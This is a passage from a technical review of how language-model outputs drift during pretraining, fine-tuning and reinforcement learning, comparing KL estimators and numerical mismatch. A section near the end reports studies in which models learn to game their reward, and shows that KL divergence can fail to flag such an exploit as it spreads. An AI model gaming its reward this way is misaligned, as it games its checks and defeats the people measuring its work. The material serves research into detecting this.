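These swings seem to conflict with what Kishino and colleagues found late in Pythia's training, where the typical KL over 1,000 steps was only 0.011 bits per byte and grew slowly with distance. Their growth exponents for each model, for the squared distance between weights and for the KL between outputs, were:

| Pythia model | Exponent for weights | Exponent for outputs |
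|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The weights spread almost like a random walk, which has an exponent of 1, but the outputs spread far more slowly.

Kishino and colleagues suggest that the weights can drift without much effect because many weight settings produce the same outputs. This can explain why the outputs move little, but probably not why the exponent is low. If the outputs responded smoothly to small changes in the weights, a random walk in the weights would produce a smaller random walk in the outputs, still with an exponent near 1. For the exponent to be as low as 0.2, much of the movement in the outputs has to reverse.

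A simple example gives about the right numbers. Suppose each checkpoint's outputs consist of a slowly moving centre plus a random fluctuation that is gone by the next checkpoint. The fluctuations contribute 0.010 bits per byte to the KL between any two checkpoints, and the movement of the centre adds 0.001 for every 1,000 steps. The KL is then 0.011 after 1,000 steps and 0.020 after 10,000, an exponent of about 0.26. In such a run, most of the change between neighbouring checkpoints is temporary. If late reversals were common, they would produce a low exponent, so a low exponent does not contradict them.

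The average KL is small because it covers ordinary text, in which very few tokens depend on the choice between a sequence and a sum. Suppose one text in a thousand contains one such token, and its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1. By the log-likelihood method, this complete reversal of an answer would add about 0.0000036 bits per byte to the KL, which is roughly 1/3000 of the typical late change and too small to see in the curve.

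Kishino and colleagues' text filter may also have hidden relevant changes. The text they found to jump most was a repeated string of symbols, and several of Wen and colleagues' tests measure how strongly a model continues a pattern. Other differences also make the results hard to compare directly. The largest Pythia model in the table has about a fifth as many parameters as the larger OLMo 3, and the exponent rises with size. Nobody appears to have measured the exponent for OLMo 3. Calculating the KL on ordinary text and on the sums at the same OLMo 3 checkpoints would show how much the two can differ.

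### Choosing a checkpoint for further training

Developers usually continue from the last pretraining checkpoint, but Wen and colleagues used their tests to look for a better one. They picked two checkpoints of the larger OLMo 3: one at 4.5 trillion tokens with consistently high scores, and one at 4.9 trillion with consistently low scores. They then gave both the same further training:

| Further training | Test | From 4.5 trillion tokens | From 4.9 trillion tokens |
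|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| General, with some safety examples | Resistance to attacks that supply the start of a harmful reply | 53% | 21% |

The earlier checkpoint also did better on these tests than the final checkpoints from pretraining and from the next training stage. The difference in safety is especially large, but the 6.5-point difference on GPQA is less certain. If each model answered the 448 questions in the main version of GPQA once, the standard error of that difference would be about 3 points, or nearly half the difference itself. Random variation in the further training would add to the uncertainty.

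Two checkpoints also can't show how well the tests predict later performance. Wen and colleagues tried a few more near the chosen pair, and the one at 4.5 trillion tokens remained the best. A stronger check would be to choose perhaps twenty checkpoints at random, train them in the same way, and calculate the correlation between their scores before and after that training.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that the last checkpoint isn't always the best starting point, because very long pretraining can make a model worse after further training. The one-billion-parameter OLMo scored over 2% lower after instruction tuning when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues attribute this to the length of pretraining, whereas mode-hopping would make good and bad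 checkpoints alternate. Testing the checkpoints between 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens could help distinguish these explanations, because a steady decline would give the intermediate checkpoints intermediate scores.

The best token count in one run may not be the best in another. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints of a run also tended to vary more between runs with different starting weights ($R^2 = 0.82$) or a different data order ($R^2 = 0.86$). If the same relationship holds for Wen and colleagues' tests, a new run of OLMo 3 would probably have good and bad checkpoints at different token counts, and its developers would have to test for them again.

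## Tracking drift from the starting model in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

When developers train a checkpoint further, that checkpoint is the natural reference for measuring the training's effects. Unlike an untrained model, it already writes fluent text and is usually fairly close to the models trained from it, so moderate changes are detectable.

In reinforcement learning, the starting model is also part of the training itself. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give the usual objective:

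$$\max_\theta\; E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the current model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, $R$ the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Amini and colleagues explain that the penalty stops the model from increasing its reward at the expense of fluent text. The current model comes first in this KL, so the KL rises more when the model gains new kinds of answer than when it loses old ones.

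Some algorithms leave out the KL penalty, but researchers can still measure the KL divergence from the starting model. Others change the reference model during the run. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests resets, which periodically replace the reference with a more recent model. At each reset, the logged KL drops even though the outputs haven't changed, so researchers need one fixed reference to plot drift over the whole run.

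### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

Training software rarely computes the full next-token sums, partly because of the memory needed to store the distributions, which *KDRL* (2025) calls prohibitive. It usually works from the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually sampled. Let $r$ be the starting model's probability for such a token divided by the current model's. The three common estimators are

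$$K_1 = -\ln r, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac12(\ln r)^2, \qquad K_3 = r - 1 - \ln r$$

K1 is correct on average but can be negative, and K2 is biased. K3 adds $r-1$ to K1. This term averages to zero over the current model's tokens, so K3 is correct on average like K1, and it is also never negative.

K3 is very accurate when the models are close. In the earlier example with probabilities of (0.50, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.49), the true KL is 0.0002. For a single token, K1 gives about −0.02 or +0.02, while K3 gives 0.000197 or 0.000203, so one token is nearly enough to estimate the KL with K3.

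It can fail badly when training has almost eliminated something that the starting model often wrote. Suppose the starting model chose equally between two tokens, and the current model chooses the first 99.9% of the time. The true KL is 0.685 nats:

| | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the common token | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Value for the rare token | −6.2 | 19 | 493 |
| Long-run average | 0.685 | 0.26 | 0.685 |
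| Estimate from 500 tokens, none of them rare | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Estimate from 500 tokens, one of them rare | 0.68 | 0.28 | 1.18 |

About 61% of such batches contain no rare token and 30% contain exactly one. A K3 curve would therefore be at 0.19, far below the true value, for most batches and jump to 1.18 or more for the rest, even if the model did not change.

This problem explains why K3 did so much worse than K1 in the film-review experiment by Amini and colleagues. The extreme values came from occasional negative reviews, which were far more probable under the starting model. For some prompts the variance of K3 can be infinite, so a larger batch does not guarantee a steady curve. Amini and colleagues applied K3 to whole texts, where the ratios for single tokens multiply. Token-by-token estimates should have fewer extreme values, but they can still jump, as the table shows.

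An estimator can also give the right KL on average and still push training in the wrong direction. Shah and colleagues tried K1 and K3 in two places, as a deduction from the reward and as a term in the loss, on mathematics problems with a Qwen and a Llama model:

| Estimator and place | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable, best scores |
| K1 in the loss | No, it averages to zero | Sometimes unstable |
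| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable, lower scores |

K2 has the opposite problem from K3. Its value is biased, but when it is used in the loss, its gradient is correct on average for any given preceding text (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*). When a run collapses, where the KL term enters is therefore worth checking before looking for a cause in what the model learned.

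### Fast early change in clinical training

A large shift at the start of fine-tuning is normal. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. They saved 18 checkpoints per model at logarithmic intervals. Before testing each checkpoint, they merged its weights with the starting model's to preserve its ability to follow instructions, so their results describe the merged models.

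Each merged model answered 216 medical prompts. Doll and colleagues counted how often each token occurred in the answers and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the starting model's counts. At every model size, most of the shift came within about the first 2 billion tokens of training. They then fitted a curve that rises steeply and levels off,

$$y(x) = y_0 + (A-y_0)\left(1-e^{-x/\tau}\right)$$

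which completes 90% of its rise at $x = \tau\ln 10$. The median results were:

| Measure | Training tokens to reach 90% of the change | Fits kept |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the answers, judged by another model | 1.7 billion | 8 of 8 |
| Jensen-Shannon shift in word use | 1.9 billion | 5 of 8 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions | 3.5 billion | 6 of 8 |

The models apparently learned to write in a medical style before they had learned most of the medical facts. Ratings for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while ratings for factual accuracy kept improving. The difference in timing between preference and accuracy is uncertain, though (p = 0.06 across the six models with usable fits for both).

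The learning-rate schedule doesn't explain why the shift levelled off. The rate rose for the first tenth of the run and then fell along a cosine curve, so at 2 billion tokens it was still at least 96% of its peak. The results are also not evidence of a sudden shift, because the fitted curve is always steepest at the start and would look similar whether the early change was smooth or abrupt. Token counts also miss changes in word order, and two batches of answers from the same model would differ somewhat by chance.

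### A few positions carry most of the shift

In reinforcement learning, averaging divergence from the starting model over all tokens can hide the most important changes. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. They calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the trained and starting models' next-token distributions at each position in texts written by the trained model.

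One study compared two trained versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on AIME, a mathematics competition. With the SimpleRL recipe, more than 98% of token positions had almost no divergence from the starting model. With DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger updates, the figure was still more than 83%. Average divergence was highest near the start of an answer and rose slightly again near the end. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed far more positions.

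Meng and colleagues then tested whether these few positions mattered. They let one model write the answer but took the next token from the other model wherever the two diverged by more than a threshold. For AIME 2024:

| Main writer | Tokens supplied by | Tokens actually changed per answer | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | SimpleRL model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
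| SimpleRL model | Starting model | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Starting model | DAPO model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO model | Starting model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Swapping a few percent of the tokens was enough to add or remove the whole benefit of training. Most replacements were tokens the starting model already ranked highly. At positions with high divergence, the trained model's most likely token was among the starting model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was decisive.

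High percentiles of the divergence across positions are more informative than the average for tracking drift. If 2% of positions have a divergence of 0.2 nats and the rest have none, the average is only 0.004 nats. Gaps between models are similarly concentrated in distillation, when a small model learns from a larger one's probabilities for text the small model writes. Shao and colleagues found that the 5% of tokens with the largest gaps between the two models accounted for 54% of the summed size of the token gradients.

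Meng and colleagues also followed a smaller Qwen model through 200 steps of DAPO training. The divergence grew steadily, and fastest at the positions that changed most. They compared the set of strongly changed positions at each checkpoint with the final set, and the overlap rose sharply near the end. The choice of reference may explain this apparent late shift, because the overlap has to reach 100% at the final checkpoint and, as in pretraining, any checkpoint can look unusually similar to its immediate neighbours. Repeating the comparison with a reference checkpoint from the middle of the run would show whether the sharp rise moves with the reference.

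### When a model starts to game its reward

The clearest cases of abrupt change in reinforcement learning involve reward gaming (also called reward hacking), in which a model scores well without doing the task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced it in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a judge that gave extra points for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the two scores diverged.

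Gaming appeared in six of eight set-ups, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of the six, use of the rewarded feature then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. Wang and colleagues estimated the start with 12 different pairs of thresholds, and the spread of these estimates gives a rough measure of how sharp the shift was. In one run, all 12 estimates were within 4 steps of each other. In the run that rewarded a rigid answer format, they were up to 142 steps apart, so the estimated start depended mostly on the choice of thresholds.

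Repeated runs also differ a lot. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which Qwen models learned to solve programming problems with exploitable tests. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers gamed the test. When they used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five others with the same recipe, the average error was 23.5%. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, had an error of 11.3%. At each step, it adjusts the logits of correct, gaming and other answers according to what the model has sampled. This reproduces the broad shape of the real curves without a special rule for a sudden switch.

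A simpler calculation shows how steady learning can produce an abrupt onset, and why KL may not give a warning. Suppose 1% of a model's answers use an exploit that earns one extra point. In basic reinforcement learning, the log-odds of the exploit rise at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that use it, because a model rarely learns from something it rarely tries. If nothing else about the answers changes:

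| Answers using the exploit | Share of the time from 1% to 90% | KL from the starting model, nats per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 42% | 0.004 |
| 10% | 78% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 89% | 1.61 |
| 90% | 100% | 3.82 |

The exploit takes nearly four-fifths of the time to reach 10% of answers, then rises to 90% in the remaining time. KL rises as the exploit spreads, not before. At 10% it is only 0.14 nats, which the KL from ordinary learning could easily hide, since the film-review model was 6.76 nats from its starting point. Even if every answer used the exploit, the KL would be only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats per answer, or less than 0.005 nats per token in a thousand-token answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can adopt an easy exploit, such as a flattering tone, with very little effect on total KL.

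Some other measurements may give earlier warning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a score based on probes of the model crossed a threshold near step 124, about 40 steps before gaming reached a sustained 25% of answers. These figures are averages over runs, and the threshold was descriptive, so the lead in a new run could be quite different.

High KL accompanied reward gaming in *PROWL* (2026), although the model there played a video game instead of writing text. Its reward was the error of a second model that predicted what would happen in the game. With a weak KL penalty, the player moved away from its starting model and, late in training, swung the camera about twice as fast as players under stronger penalties. The high KL is only weak evidence of gaming, because a weaker penalty allows more drift of any kind. High KL can also be harmless. *Learning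 a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a model trained with a more cautious reward was far from its starting point but still of high quality.

There is therefore little evidence that KL reveals sudden changes in behaviour. The three language-model studies use rewards or the gaming itself, not KL, to date the start of gaming. They show that behaviour can change quickly, but not whether KL would have jumped before, during or after the change. Plotting KL alongside the gaming rate in similar runs would be an easy way to find out.

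### The same weights, two sets of probabilities

Numerical error can also make a model seem to drift. Reinforcement learning usually uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to train on them. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently and can assign different probabilities to the same token. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to the low precision of bfloat16, which uses 7 bits for the fractional part of a number. FP16, another 16-bit format, uses 10 bits, which makes it eight times as precise. It covers a narrower range, so the software has to rescale the loss to keep small gradients from becoming zero. Switching to FP16 greatly reduced the mismatch and made training more stable.

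*Relax* (2026) measured the effect on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average gap between the two programs' log-probabilities was 0.0122 with bfloat16 and 0.0016 with FP16. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the bfloat16 figure corresponds to a false KL of about 0.12 nats for a thousand-token answer, almost as much as the exploit adds at 10% use in the table above. The FP16 figure corresponds to about 0.002 nats. The average reward also became positive earlier with FP16, after about 15 steps compared with 30 for bfloat16, although the final rewards were similar.

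The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their components. A tiny rounding difference can send a token through different components in the two programs. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express the disagreement as a difference $\varepsilon$ in log-odds. If the training program gives a token probability $p$ and the generating program gives it $q$, then

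$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

When $\varepsilon=3$, the ratio is 1.19 for a token with $p=0.99$ but 18 for one with $p=0.1$. Training software often multiplies each token's update by this ratio to correct for the mismatch, so a few improbable tokens can dominate a batch's total update. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, $e^\varepsilon$ averaged about 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million. Yu and colleagues cap the ratio, with a tighter cap for more probable tokens. Another remedy, routing replay, makes both programs send each token through the same components.

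A simple check is to calculate KL before the first training step. The current and starting models are identical at that point, so anything above zero comes from the software. The check works only if it uses probabilities from the same two programs as the real KL curve. If one program supplies both sets, the KL will be zero at the start, and the mismatch has to be measured separately.

### Telling the three cases apart

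Fast early adaptation, a later change in behaviour and an estimator spike can look alike on a KL curve, but a few checks usually separate them:

| Check | Fast early adaptation | Later change in behaviour | Estimator spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw new samples from the same checkpoint | Similar KL | Similar KL | Usually a much lower KL |
| Calculate exact next-token sums on the sampled text | Rise remains | Rise remains, perhaps at few positions | Spike disappears or shrinks |
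| Measure the next few checkpoints | Change continues but slows | Change persists or spreads | KL returns to its usual level |
| List the largest contributions | Many prompts and positions | Similar positions in many answers | One or a few rare tokens |
| Test behaviour on fixed prompts | Broad change, often in style | One behaviour becomes much more common | No change |

The easiest check is to draw several new batches of samples, because a single batch could miss the rare token or happen to include it again. If the rise remains, the next check is to compute both models' probabilities with the same program at the same precision, because a numerical mismatch can persist across batches and be mistaken for learning.

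The checks in the table start from a visible rise in KL, but reward gaming may not cause one. As with other rare outputs, it is better to track a known exploit directly. In the example above, as the exploit grows from 1% to 10% of answers, its log-odds rise clearly, from −4.6 to −2.2, while KL barely moves.
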